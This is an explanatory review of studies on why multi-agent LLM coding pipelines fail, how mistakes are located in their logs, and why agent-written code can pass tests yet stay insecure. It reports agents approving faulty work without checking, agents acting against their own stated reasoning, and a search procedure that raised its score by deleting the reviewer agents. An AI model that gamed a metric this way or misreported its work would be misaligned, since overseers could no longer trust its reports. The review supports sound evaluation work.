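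Verification failures are the smallest of the three groups, but the 23.5% figure understates how often checking failed, because every faulty program that a pipeline delivers has got past whatever checks it had, wherever the fault began. For example, the programmer agent didn't follow instructions when it wrote the Wordle program's word list, and review also failed because no other agent objected. MAST classifies the failures in a log, but it doesn't identify the step that caused the run to fail, and none of its 14 modes covers security weaknesses.

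### Changing ChatDev

Cemri and colleagues then tried to improve ChatDev without changing the model. They first rewrote the agents' role instructions so that each agent kept to its job and respected the company hierarchy. This raised ChatDev's success rate on ProgramDev by 9.4 percentage points.

A second version raised it by 15.6 points over the original. It added a check on whether the program met the user's high-level goal, not just whether the code was in order. It also replaced ChatDev's one-way sequence with a loop, so unsatisfactory work could go back for another attempt. The gain therefore can't be credited to the new check alone. Still, it makes sense to add the two together, because finding faults isn't much use if the agents can't act on them.

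The gains of 9.4 and 15.6 points are small, equivalent to three and five extra programs out of 32. Some of the difference could be chance, because language models give different answers from one run to the next. The starting success rate was about one in three, so even the better version probably still failed on around half of these easy tasks.

Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) report in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail Using IT-Bench and MAST* that manual fixes such as better prompts brought gains of about 15.6% at most. They report gains of up to 53% from larger changes, such as adding an agent that keeps reminding the others of the current state of the task, or a fixed set of rules for when to stop. They don't establish that the two percentages measure the same thing.

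### MetaGPT makes different mistakes

By these labels, MetaGPT had fewer design and coordination failures than ChatDev, but 1.56 times as many verification failures.

This is roughly what one would expect from their designs. MetaGPT's fixed documents give its agents fewer chances to go off task or repeat themselves than ChatDev's open conversations do. ChatDev has a whole phase for testing, while MetaGPT's QA engineer can write tests as superficial as the colour checks in Hong and colleagues' demonstration.

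MAST mostly measures how clean a system's log is, not whether the finished program works. Its failure count gives the same weight to an agent that repeats itself once as to one that leaves out half the program. The count therefore doesn't show that MetaGPT is the better system except for its testing. On E2EDev, which assessed only the finished software, MetaGPT met far fewer requirements than ChatDev.

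### Fewer failures after removing the checkers

The Berkeley team later ran into this problem itself. Cemri, Pan and colleagues, in *Automating Algorithm Discovery*, let a program called OpenEvolve redesign a small MetaGPT-style team consisting of a coder, a tester and a reviewer. OpenEvolve made a change to the team's code, ran the team on ProgramDev tasks, and had a model label the logs. It kept changes that raised this score, where *n* is the number of failures per log:

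score = 1 / (1 + *n*)

The original team had 38 failures across six tasks, or 6.3 per log, for a score of 0.136. After 46 rounds, it had about one failure per log and scored 0.50.

Some of the changes were simple. The coder's original instructions said only that it was an expert Python programmer. The new ones told it to produce code and not to plan, review or explain. The reviewer was no longer allowed to write full programs.

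OpenEvolve also added a fourth agent, a verifier that uses ordinary code instead of a language model's judgment. It checks that the program and its tests are valid Python, that the tests contain a test function or an assertion (a line stating what must be true), and that they mention at least one function in the program. These checks are fast, and an agent's claims can't change their results. But the verifier never runs the tests, so the chess program that broke the rules of chess would pass if it came with a test file that mentioned one of its functions.

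In another experiment, the researchers let OpenEvolve change the number of agents as well. It removed the tester and the reviewer and added a second coder. The programs got worse, but the score rose to about 0.5, the same as for the good design, because no agent was left to check the work and verification failures no longer appeared in the logs.

The researchers respond by forbidding the search from removing verification. This prevents that particular exploit, but the underlying problem is the score, which counts the failures a judge sees in the log and doesn't measure whether the program works. Even for the successful redesign, the researchers report the score but not how many of the six programs worked as intended. Buyers therefore have reason to be wary of a low failure count as evidence of a pipeline's quality. A pipeline that checks its work thoroughly also gives the judge more checks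 to find fault with.

### Would better models fix this?

Cemri and colleagues conjecture that these failures come largely from how the systems are organised, and that better models alone therefore won't fix them. They point out that ChatDev improved when they changed its organisation and kept the model the same. This shows that organisation matters, but finding out whether a better model would also have helped would take a separate experiment.

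The Berkeley study did compare models, but its dataset contains only GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, and versions of Claude, Qwen and CodeLlama, none newer than early 2025. That range is too narrow and too old to test a claim about what much better models will do.

The closest thing to a replication in 2026 is a study by Sebin and colleagues, some of whom co-wrote the original. They applied MAST to 310 logs of an agent investigating faults in computer systems, such as an outage in a cluster of servers. The agent ran on three models of very different ability. The agent's main score, recall, is roughly the share of the real causes it named.

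| Model | Mean recall | Failure modes per failed run | Runs that lost earlier conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.5% | 2.6 | 0% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.6% | 4.7 | 7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.4% | 5.3 | 24% |

Better models clearly prevented some of these failures. The strongest of the three never lost track of the conversation and failed in half as many ways. Its actions contradicted its reasoning in 31% of runs, compared with 94% for the weakest. This mismatch is the most common failure in MAST's misalignment group, so much of what looked like poor coordination in 2025 may have come from weak models.

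Wrong verification persisted and was the best predictor of failure across all three models. With Gemini 3 Flash, it was 52% more common in failed runs than in successful ones. The agent often found the right signals but declared the job done without confirming them. Sebin and colleagues advise developers never to let a model judge its own work, and to require evidence from a tool, such as a cleared alert, before a run ends.

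Part of that prediction is true by definition. An agent can wrongly approve a final answer only if the answer is wrong, so wrong approvals will always be concentrated in failed runs. Sebin and colleagues also list wrong verification among the failures that a run can recover from, which is hard to reconcile with calling it the strongest predictor of failure. Their agent also wasn't a team with company roles, so the study is better evidence about models checking their own work than about reviewers checking somebody else's.

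Other recent papers add less evidence than they seem to. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) says its failure rates come from its own logs, but they match the Berkeley percentages to the decimal, so they are almost certainly copied. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) studied agents that can consult stronger models, and applied MAST to their failed attempts to fix bugs in real software. Verification failures remained common in every arrangement. When the consultations were imposed from outside, the logs also contained many cases of agents ignoring the advice. The paper labelled only failed runs, so its figures can't show how many failures the advice prevented.

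Models have become much better at building small games like those in ProgramDev. When GPT-6 Astra worked alone on Zhang and colleagues' browser games, more than half passed checks much stricter than whether a game broadly worked, although it still delivered *Diner Dasher* with its main control broken. The conjecture looks too pessimistic about models in general, but roughly right that an agent will keep approving faulty work if nothing forces it to look at the evidence.

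An experiment on ChatDev and MetaGPT supports the more optimistic half of this. In *MASIF*, Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026) looked for small errors that did not decide a run's outcome on their own. They found at least one in 54.3% of 258 successful runs, many of them from the Berkeley dataset. An error in a log is therefore weak evidence that the result is wrong.

The researchers then went back to the point of such an error, had Gemini 3.1 Pro write a corrected step, and let the run continue from there. As a control, they restarted other copies of the run with the error left in. The tasks were multiple-choice exam questions, and the runs used a smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B.

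| System | Failed runs rescued, error left in | Failed runs rescued, error corrected | Successful runs still right after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev | 8.0% | 35.8% | 96.7% |
| MetaGPT | 1.0% | 47.2% | 91.7% |

Correcting one step rescued between a third and a half of the failed runs, with no change to the roles or the order of work. The stronger model may sometimes have rescued a run by supplying the answer, which is much easier with a multiple-choice question than with a chess program. But about one in twelve of MetaGPT's previously successful runs ended with a wrong answer after the correction, compared with one in fifty when the researchers left the error alone.

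## Who and When: finding the mistake in the log

Correcting a single step can make a failed run succeed, but someone has to find that step first. Researchers use the term failure attribution for identifying, from the log of a failed run, the agent and the step that caused the failure. A complete log is the main thing an auditor gets from a pipeline, and it is much less useful if nobody can find the mistake in it.

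### The earliest mistake that mattered

A run can contain many harmless mistakes. To separate them from the harmful ones, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, ask what would have happened otherwise. Take a failed run *τ*, replace one agent's mistaken action at step *t* with a correct one, keep everything before it, and let the later steps adjust. Call the new run *τ*′, and let *Z* be 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one. The mistake is a "decisive error" if:

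*Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ*′) = 0

If a run has several decisive errors, the earliest one counts as the cause.

Suppose a user asks for a Gomoku game in which only a line of exactly five wins, and the finished game also accepts six. The log has four steps:

1. The product manager agent writes "exactly five stones in a row" but misspells the game's name.
2. The architect agent shortens the rule to "five in a row".
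3. The programmer agent writes a function that accepts five or more.
4. The reviewer agent approves it.

Correcting the spelling wouldn't have fixed the game, so step 1 isn't decisive. Correcting any of the other three mistakes would have, if the reviewer could send the code back. The architect's mistake came first, so the architect is responsible under the definition. This makes sense for a developer who wants to fix the problem at its source, but an auditor may care just as much that the reviewer approved the code.

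The definition also depends on a hypothetical run, but Zhang and colleagues' annotators judged by reading the logs. Their written guidelines also differ a little from the formula. If several agents made mistakes, annotators were to choose the agent with the most serious one first, and then a step. In the Gomoku example, they could reasonably have blamed the programmer.

### 184 failed runs

The resulting dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs. In 126 of them, a program had assembled a team of agents for one particular question. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a general assistant from Microsoft in which an "orchestrator" agent directs others that browse the web, open files, and write and run code.

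The tasks in Who&When are research questions, such as when a certain Florida train was due at a certain station. As in ChatDev, agents with different jobs take turns and rely on one another's messages, but no agent writes a requirements document or a design for the others to follow. Each question also has one short answer, so a run is either right or wrong, whereas a program can meet nine requirements and fail the tenth. Results from Who&When therefore apply only loosely to software pipelines.

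Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of having a model read a log:

- **All at once:** the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step:** the model reads from the beginning and stops at the first step it considers a mistake.
- **Halving:** the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this with that half until one step is left.

These are the results for GPT-4o when it didn't know the right answer to the question, which is the usual position of somebody auditing new software:

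| Method | Assembled teams: agent | Assembled teams: step | Magentic-One: agent | Magentic-One: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| All at once | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Halving | 30.1% | 16.6% | 36.2% | 6.9% |

For the assembled teams, all three methods were worse than guessing at finding the step. Giving the model the right answer to the task raised the step-by-step method's accuracy at this to 25.5%. The paper's best-known figures are 53.5% for finding the agent, from the all-at-once method, and 14.2% for finding the step, from the step-by-step method. Each is an average of the results with and without the answer, and no single method achieved both.

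Naming the agent is easier than naming the step, partly because each agent usually acts several times. A model can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out.

Step-by-step reading also uses many more tokens, because the model rereads everything so far at each step. To reach step 30 of a 50-step log, it reads 1 + 2 + … + 30 = 465 steps' worth of text, compared with 50 for reading the log once. On the Magentic-One logs, step-by-step reading used about 88,000 tokens per log, against 17,000 for reading all at once. A combined method, which first identified the agent at fault from the whole log and then searched only that agent's steps, found 12.3% of the mistaken steps and used 149,000 tokens.

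The methods were more useful when their results were combined across many logs. All three correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the most frequent cause of Magentic-One's failures. That helps a developer decide which agent to improve, but it doesn't help an auditor who has one faulty program.

Later tests on the same logs show modest progress. *DeFA* (2026) reports that step-by-step reading found the exact step in 22% to 27% of the 184 runs and came within three steps in about 60%. Most of these logs have no more than ten steps, so coming within three is less impressive than it sounds.

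Every log in Who&When comes from a failed run, and the all-at-once prompt instructs the model to choose an agent even if none made an obvious mistake. With that prompt, the model would probably also blame an agent if an auditor gave it the log of a successful run.

### The experts weren't sure either

Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the 184 logs, or about 27 minutes per log. Each was unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels, and the three settled these cases by discussion.

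Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, reviewed 29 of the Magentic-One labels and considered 14 of them uncertain. In nine of those cases, the agents had made several separate attempts at the question, each with its own mistake. In five, two agents shared the blame. For example, the orchestrator told the web-browsing agent to click on a control that didn't exist, and that agent clicked on an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem. In seven, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step. (Some cases had more than one problem.)

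GPT-5's answers matched 53% of the labels that Ma and colleagues considered certain, but only 7% of the uncertain ones. Uncertain labels in the answer key therefore account for some of the models' low scores. The way the logs are presented accounts for some more. When GPT-4o was given a whole Magentic-One log at once, along with the correct answer to the task, numbering the steps and adding a short reminder of the annotators' guidelines raised its accuracy from 6% to 24%. Any pipeline could easily number its steps.

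Researchers can avoid disputed labels by planting the mistake themselves. Who&When Pro, a much larger successor, contains 12,326 failed runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), its creators inserted one error into each of many successful runs and kept the runs that then failed, so they know which step was responsible. *BLADE* (2026) notes that some of the logs come from MetaGPT, which brings the research closer to software pipelines. But a planted error in an otherwise sound run may be easier to spot than a natural one, which often has other mistakes around it.

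### Testing a diagnosis by changing the run

Ma and colleagues' own system, DoVer, tests each diagnosis by rerunning the agents. It divides a log into separate attempts, proposes a faulty step in each, rewrites the orchestrator's plan or instruction at that step, and runs the agents again from there three times. These reruns succeeded 17.6% of the time on the Who&When questions and 27.5% of the time on a set of easier questions.

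A failed rerun can also show that a diagnosis was wrong. For the question about the Florida train, the diagnosis was that the web-browsing agent hadn't found a data file. DoVer told the agent to open the file, and it did, but the run still failed. The agent had already opened that file in the original run. On the Who&When questions, around 60% of the diagnoses remained undecided, usually because the agents couldn't carry out the new instruction. For instance, one agent couldn't scroll to the bottom of a page until the researchers gave it a tool for that.

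A successful rerun isn't conclusive either, because a model may do better on a second try without any help. Restarting with the error left in, as Huang and colleagues did for ChatDev and MetaGPT, is a valuable control for this.

### Logs of coding agents

Research in 2026 turned to longer logs and to agents that write code. For *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) spent 62.5 hours labelling 170 failed runs. Their system derives rules from an agent's tool descriptions, any written policy, and the run so far. For example, if an agent reports that a shop has 11 kinds of T-shirt, a rule checks that number against the shop's data. A model then uses the log, a list of broken rules and the evidence for each to identify the first failure from which the agents didn't recover.

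The table gives the share of steps that GPT-5 identified exactly, with AgentRx in its best configuration for each kind of log:

| Source of the logs | Median steps | GPT-5 alone | With AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud service incidents | 3 | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Samples from the Berkeley data and Who&When | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |
| Magentic-One | 33 | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| Online shop assistant | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% |

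The 82.5% mostly reflects how short the logs are, since GPT-5 alone did nearly as well. The second row is the most relevant here because some of its 45 runs come from software-development agents. The rules helped there, but they can also lead to a wrong diagnosis. In one Magentic-One run, the orchestrator treated a PDF as downloaded when it wasn't. AgentRx instead identified the mistake as a safety filter blocking the agents much later, which was a real problem but not the original one.

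The best result for finding the exact step of a mistake in long coding logs comes from Wang, Xie and Huo (2026), in *TrajAudit*. They collected 102 failed attempts by single agents to fix bugs or add features in real projects, averaging 52 steps. About three quarters of the text in these logs is output from tools, such as file listings. TrajAudit hides any tool output that contains neither a code change nor a word like "error", but the model can reopen it if necessary. TrajAudit also has the model first read the failing test and guess which phase of the work went wrong.

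With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this method found the exact step in 52.0% of runs, compared with 24.5% for reading everything at once. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it found the exact step in 55.9% of runs and came within three steps in 70.6%. Gemini's explanation of the mistake matched the annotators' in only 45.9% of cases, so a developer who trusted it would often look for the wrong problem even when looking at the right step.

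The labels are unusually good. The annotators took 30 of the runs, corrected the step they had blamed, without looking at the reference solution, and let the agent continue. All 30 then succeeded, which shows that correcting the blamed step was enough, though not that it was the earliest decisive error.

The selection of runs favoured the method, though. From 500 candidates, Wang and colleagues removed those with unclear tasks or unfair tests, and every run with more than one failing test, because several failures can have several causes. They also left out multi-agent systems to avoid coordination failures. They expect the method to work on each agent's log within a team, but a ChatDev program with a dozen faults and several agents to blame would be harder.

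TrajAudit's accuracy also dropped from 52.0% to 34.3% when it didn't first look at the failing test. Much of its success therefore depends on evidence that may not be in the agent's log. An auditor has much less to work with when a pipeline keeps every message but has no good tests.

*CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) covers thousands of runs by coding agents, and the task is to find all the faulty steps in the stage that caused the failure. Its system arranges the log as a tree. Steps that only look at files stay on the same branch, and each step that changes something starts a new one, so a model can skip long stretches of the log. With GPT-5, 45% of the steps the system flagged were faulty, and it found 51% of the faulty steps. When GPT-5 read the plain log instead, those figures were 17% and 21%. Giving the diagnosis to the original agent as a hint also helped it succeed on some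 tasks it had failed.

### People reading logs

*Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) presents AGDebugger, a tool that lets developers pause a team of agents, return to an earlier message, edit it and continue from there. Fourteen people who had experience with language models tried it on two failed Magentic-One runs of 71 and 90 messages. In one run, the agents had to find how many times a baseball player batted in 1977.

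Six participants each looked for the errors in two runs, spending 15 minutes on one with the full tool and 15 minutes on the other with a version that only displayed the messages. They found plausible faults, such as the web-browsing agent misreading a table that the orchestrator had not told it to sort first. But the researchers judged the descriptions of the faults equally good with both versions, so editing the messages didn't noticeably help people find faults. Participants spent about ten of the 15 minutes reading before they changed anything. Five of the six still preferred the full tool.

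The other eight participants received a list of the known errors and had 30 minutes to steer the agents to the right answer. Only two succeeded, both by editing an early message. Some of the others wrote sensible instructions that the web-browsing agent couldn't follow, such as to visit three websites in one go. They also found it hard to tell whether an edit had worked, because the agents' replies vary from run to run even without an edit.

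With only six people and two runs, the study can't rule out a moderate benefit from editing. A larger gap is that every participant had the log, so the study shows that experienced developers can find faults in a log of about 7,000 words, but not whether they find more than they would from the result alone. Two studies of software agents have the same limitation, because both compared a new viewer with a plainer way of reading logs. *AgentStepper* (2026) had twelve participants, all computer science students or PhD candidates, and *Graphectory Viewer* (2026) had five.

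### What an agent wrote and why it acted

A log can show that the architect agent wrote "five in a row" at step 2. It may also contain the agent's explanation, perhaps that it shortened the rule for readability. The same model generated that explanation, which may not describe what caused the change. The Berkeley team often found agents acting against their own stated reasoning, so an auditor shouldn't treat an agent's explanation as the cause of what it did.

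Many logs contain even less. In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, a survey of 90 studies, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) count a log as recording reasoning only if it includes plans or rationales that the agent "explicitly exposed", not just prompts, replies and actions. They also warn that a detailed log may not be enough evidence for a conclusion about the agent's behaviour.

Rerunning the agents gives better evidence of causes. If restoring the word "exactly" to the architect's message repeatedly leads to a correct game, and restarting from the unchanged message doesn't, then the missing word mattered, whatever the architect wrote about it. But Ma and colleagues couldn't replay the published logs from Who&When or the Berkeley study, because those contain the agents' messages without the saved state needed to resume, so they had to collect new runs. To support this kind of audit, a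 pipeline has to save its agents' state and files at every step. Even then, some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone before a rerun.

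## Silent security failures: code that passes its tests and review

Every method for finding the mistake in a log starts from a run known to have failed, but some security faults cause no visible failure. The program runs, its tests pass and a reviewer agent approves it, yet an attacker can still break in. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, call these silent failures. They gave 150 security tasks to seven agent frameworks, then searched for weaknesses in the code that appeared to work.

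Few researchers had studied these security failures before. Rasheed and colleagues reviewed 114 studies of multi-agent code generation. Only 11 reported a security-related challenge, and only three reported vulnerabilities in the generated code.

Four of the seven frameworks divide the work among agents: MetaGPT, ChatDev, AutoGen (whose agents converse more freely) and AgentCoder (in which one agent designs tests for another's code). The other three, Mini SWE-Agent, Aider and OpenHands, use a single agent. All seven ran on GPT-4o-mini.

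The tasks were in Python, and most asked for a repair. In 85, the agents received insecure code and had to produce a secure version. The other 65 came from real vulnerabilities in open-source projects, and the prompt named the weakness to fix. The failures are harder to excuse because security was the point of the task, although MetaGPT and ChatDev are designed to write whole programs, not to patch single files. Twenty of the 1,050 runs timed out, crashed or didn't finish, leaving 1,030.

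### Four levels of checking

The Tampere team put every patch through the same checks:

- **Level 0:** the code parses, meaning that Python can read it.
- **Level 1:** it passes the available functional checks, including its imports and any tests that come with the task.
- **Level 2:** Bandit, a static analyser, finds no high-severity problem. A static analyser reads code without running it and looks for patterns that are known to be dangerous.
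- **Level 3:** a script estimates how easily an attacker could exploit the code, and the score stays below 15.

A patch that passed levels 0 and 1 but failed level 2 or 3 became a candidate silent failure. The score at level 3, which runs from 0 to 100, is:

*R* = Σ*w* + Σ(*b* × *c* × *t*) + 10*δ* − min(2*n*, 10)

Each kind of outside input adds *w* points (4 for a web request, 3 for typed input, 2 for a file). Each dangerous operation adds *b* points, from 6 to 12, with 10 for running a system command. The multiplier *c* is 1.5 if the patch also takes outside input and 1 otherwise. The multiplier *t* is 1.3 if the operation matches the weakness in the task and 1 otherwise. If the original weak pattern is still there, *δ* is 1, which adds ten points. Each of *n* kinds of safe practice subtracts two points.

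In one task, a program built a system command from text supplied by a user, so an attacker could hide a second command in that text and the computer would run it. The agent's patch checked the text's length and renamed some variables, but it kept the call that passed the text to the system. The tests passed because they used only harmless text. Anyone skimming the changes would have seen new validation code and no sign that the vulnerability remained.

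Bandit flagged the call that the agent had kept, and the score was also high. If the user typed the text and the length check counted as one safe practice, the score is 3 + (10 × 1.5 × 1.3) + 10 − 2 = 30.5, twice the threshold. The score is only a rough guide, because the script matches patterns and doesn't test any attacks. It applies the higher multiplier whenever a patch contains both input and a dangerous operation, even if the input never reaches the operation.

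### From 252 candidates to 170 failures

The checks produced 252 candidates. The lead author read them all and rejected 82, for example because the dangerous code was in a test that nobody would deploy or because another safeguard made it harmless. Of the 170 confirmed failures, 131 were clear and 39 were partial, meaning the agent had attempted a relevant defence but left a plausible way around it. The team rated 22 of the 170 as critical and 53 as high severity.

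A second author independently judged 35 of the candidates. This author rejected three of the 27 that the lead author had accepted and accepted two of the eight that the lead author had rejected. Disagreement over what counts therefore makes the total of 170 uncertain by perhaps a tenth.

Failures that the checks never flagged are probably a bigger source of error. The confirmed failures have an average exploitability score of 11.4, below the threshold, so many of them can only have become candidates because Bandit flagged them. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) measured how much Bandit and a similar tool, Semgrep, miss. On one set of tasks, many of whose weaknesses have no recognisable pattern, the tools flagged only 4.2% to 5.6% of the programs that worked but failed a security test. On another set, which its creators had selected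 because analysers react to it, they flagged 80% to 94% of the insecure programs. Many of the Tampere tasks centre on a visibly dangerous call, so Bandit probably flagged much more than 5% of the failures there, but the true number of silent failures is still likely to be well above 170.

After the first 50 tasks, Bai and colleagues chose further ones to explore patterns that were recurring, ambiguous or rare. That is a sensible way to build a list of failure types, but it makes the overall figure of 170 out of 1,030 (16.5%) depend on their choices, so the figure doesn't estimate how often agents write insecure code in general.

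### Missing, new and inadequate defences

The largest group is omission (82 cases, 48.2%), in which the agent left out a protection the task required. In 42 of these, it kept a dangerous call from the code it had received, as in the system-command example. In another 22, nothing in the existing code suggested the protection, so the agent would have had to work out the need for it from the task.

In 52 cases (30.6%), classified as "introduction", the agent added a weakness that wasn't there before. In ten of these, it wrote a password or secret key directly into the program, where anyone who obtains the code can read it. The surrounding login code was often correct, so a reviewer who checked only whether logging in worked would have found nothing wrong.

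In the remaining 36 cases (21.2%), the agent tried to defend the program, but the defense was inadequate. One agent tried to keep users inside a permitted folder by comparing file paths as plain text. Such a check might accept any path beginning with `/srv/files`, including `/srv/files-private`.

Inadequate defences had the highest average exploitability score, 17.7, compared with 10.7 for omissions and 8.0 for introductions. Bai and colleagues suggest that a weak defence may be riskier than none, because reviewers assume somebody has dealt with the problem. Reviewers may well assume this, but the score isn't evidence that they do, since it measures patterns in the code. The team also rated 21% of omissions critical, compared with 14% of inadequate defences, which slightly favours the opposite conclusion, that having no defence is riskier.

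### Past the planner, the engineer and the reviewer

In one task, the program had to return the contents of a file that the user named. The planner agent split this into reading the file and formatting the response, but didn't specify that users should only be able to read files in a safe folder. The engineer agent followed the plan and appended the user's text to the folder's path, so a user could type a path that led out of the folder. The reviewer agent checked whether the code did everything in the plan and approved it.

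All three agents did roughly what their roles required. The plan was reasonable for honest users, the code matched the plan, and the reviewer was right that the code was complete. But no agent was assigned to consider what a hostile user might type.

Bai and colleagues traced each failure to the earliest role whose output made it visible:

| Where the failure began | Omission | Inadequate defence | Introduction | Total |
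|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning, then missed in review | 22 | 9 | 0 | 31 |
| Design left out or weakened a protection, then missed in review | 22 | 6 | 1 | 29 |
| Design added a weakness, then missed in review | 0 | 0 | 27 | 27 |
| Code, with no review | 10 | 4 | 6 | 20 |
| Code, in other patterns | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Patterns involving quality assurance | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **All multi-agent frameworks** | **54** | **20** | **41** | **115** |
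| **All single-agent frameworks** | **28** | **16** | **11** | **55** |

In 87 of the 115 multi-agent cases, the fault began in a plan or design and then got past a reviewer. This is consistent with E2EDevBench, where an incomplete design seemed to stop the developer agent from consulting the requirements. However, Bai and colleagues didn't rerun any task with a corrected plan, so they haven't shown that better plans would have prevented these failures. An engineer agent working without a plan might have left out the same protection.

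The table also can't show how often reviewers catch security faults, because the study collected only faults that survived into the final code. It excluded any fault that a reviewer caught and the engineer fixed, so the finding that reviewers "rarely flagged" these faults is close to true by definition. To measure a reviewer's success rate, researchers must also count the faults it caught, which is easier when they deliberately make an agent faulty.

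### Did dividing the work make the code less secure?

Four frameworks with 150 tasks each make 600 multi-agent runs, and three make 450 single-agent runs. Dividing the failures by these totals gives a rate per run:

| Frameworks | Omission | Inadequate defence | Introduction | Any silent failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four multi-agent | 9.0% | 3.3% | 6.8% | 19.2% |
| Three single-agent | 6.2% | 3.6% | 2.4% | 12.2% |

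(These rates include the 20 discarded runs, whose frameworks the study doesn't identify. Leaving them out would change either total by less than one point.)

Multi-agent frameworks therefore had more silent failures per run, and newly introduced weaknesses account for nearly two thirds of the difference. Failures from inadequate defences were almost equally common per run in the two groups. Single agents look more prone to them in Bai and colleagues' comparison because it uses each category's share of a group's failures (29% for single agents, 17% for multi-agent frameworks).

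The rates are still weak evidence for preferring single agents. Code that fails an ordinary test can't count as a silent failure, so a framework that often produces broken code will look safer than it is. A fair comparison would divide each framework's silent failures by its number of working patches, which the study doesn't report.

The frameworks also tended to fail on the same tasks. On 26 of the 150 tasks, at least three frameworks produced a silent failure with the same weakness, and these tasks account for 107 of the 170 silent failures. On four tasks, six of the seven frameworks did. The cause could be the model they shared, the tasks or the prompts. Whatever the cause, a user who took matching answers from two frameworks running the same model as confirmation would often have been wrong.

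### Files nobody asked for

All 27 cases in which the design itself added a weakness came from MetaGPT and ChatDev. Their designs call for configuration templates and other supporting files in addition to the requested patch, and each extra file can introduce an unsafe setting. An agent that edits one file has fewer opportunities to make this kind of mistake.

Configuration files contained 32 of the 52 introduced weaknesses. Functional tests may never exercise the unsafe setting, and the reviewer agent usually looks at the fix the user requested. Most of these weaknesses were less serious than the others (the team rated 46 of the 52 as medium), but they are among the easiest to overlook.

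An auditor should therefore list and scan every file that a pipeline produced, including the tests. In one case, the generated test code brought back a vulnerability that the patch had fixed.

### Giving one agent the job of security

Neither MetaGPT's nor ChatDev's standard team includes a security specialist. *MACGEN* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, MACGen, that adds one. A planner agent writes a plan and a coder agent drafts the program. A security advisor then looks for anything an attacker could use. If it finds something, it identifies the likely weaknesses, looks up published secure-coding standards, and writes instructions for the program, making sure they don't conflict with the program's requirements. The coder then rewrites the program, and a reviewer checks its function and security separately. The code can go back for revision up to twice.

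The main test was CWEval, a benchmark of 119 short tasks, each with functional tests and attacks on one weakness. With GPT-4o-mini, the model in the Tampere study, MACGen raised the share of programs that were both correct and secure from 46.2% to 66.4%. It also helped newer models on BaxBench, where the task is to build the server side of a web application and the tests include attacks written by experts. GPT-5.1 rose from 35.7% to 51.5% and Claude Sonnet 5 from 42% to 61%.

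Yu and colleagues also removed agents to see which ones mattered, using GPT-4o on CWEval:

| Agents working with the coder | Correct and secure |
|---|---|
| None | 50.4% |
| Planner | 54.6% |
| Reviewer | 62.2% |
| Planner, reviewer | 65.5% |
| Security advisor | 66.4% |
| Security advisor, reviewer | 66.4% |
| Planner, security advisor | 68.1% |
| All three | 70.6% |

The advisor alone provided 16 of the 20 points. A reviewer explicitly told to consider security also helped a lot on its own, but added only 2.5 points, or three programs, once the planner and the advisor were in place. Most of the benefit came from deciding what to defend against before writing the final code.

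Some of this benefit comes from the security knowledge rather than the extra agents. RESCUE, a competing method that looks up security advice and adds it to the coder's prompt, reached 67.2% with GPT-4o. It cost $0.23 on 25 Python tasks, compared with $0.91 for MACGen. MACGen had a clearer advantage with the weaker GPT-4o-mini (66.4% against 51.3%) and when Claude Sonnet 5 built the larger BaxBench applications (61% against 51%).

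An experiment with MACGen bears on whether agents should exchange documents, as in MetaGPT, or conversations, as in ChatDev. MACGen's agents normally pass on only finished artefacts, but Yu and colleagues tested a version in which most agents saw the earlier agents' reasoning and notes as well. On CWEval, this lowered GPT-4o's score by less than two points, but it lowered GPT-4o-mini's from 66.4% to 46.2%, the same as without a team. Short handovers can lose requirements, but this result suggests that passing on the full record can be worse for a weak model.

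Some familiar failures remained. In programs that must verify a digital signature, the agents' code checked the signature but accepted a whole family of algorithms instead of the exact one required. The reviewer confirmed that a defence existed but not that it was sufficient, and the Tampere team would have called it an inadequate defence. The advisor can also miss the risk altogether. With GPT-4o-mini, it classed 13 tasks as harmless and skipped the detailed analysis, and three of the resulting programs worked but were insecure.

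### Security tests and scanners

If a reviewer agent has a test, it can run the code as well as read it. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) introduces SecGent, a system in which an agent picks a likely weakness from a public catalogue and writes one functional test and one security test before any code exists. The tests then stay fixed, and a repair replaces the old code only if it passes a test that the old code failed and doesn't fail one that the old code passed.

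They compared this on CWEval with a plain prompt and with a pair of AutoGen agents, a coder and a general reviewer:

| Model | Plain prompt | Coder and general reviewer | SecGent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of four open models | 52% | 59% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 81% | 88% | 92% |

With the open models, the general reviewer was better at restoring missing functions than at finding security faults. SecGent improved both. The descriptions of likely weaknesses seem to have contributed more than the tests, since test feedback raised the score by at most 6.7%. Claude Code, a single agent, scored 87.9% on 48 of the tasks with Sonnet 5.5 and a prompt about security, compared with 93.3% for SecGent.

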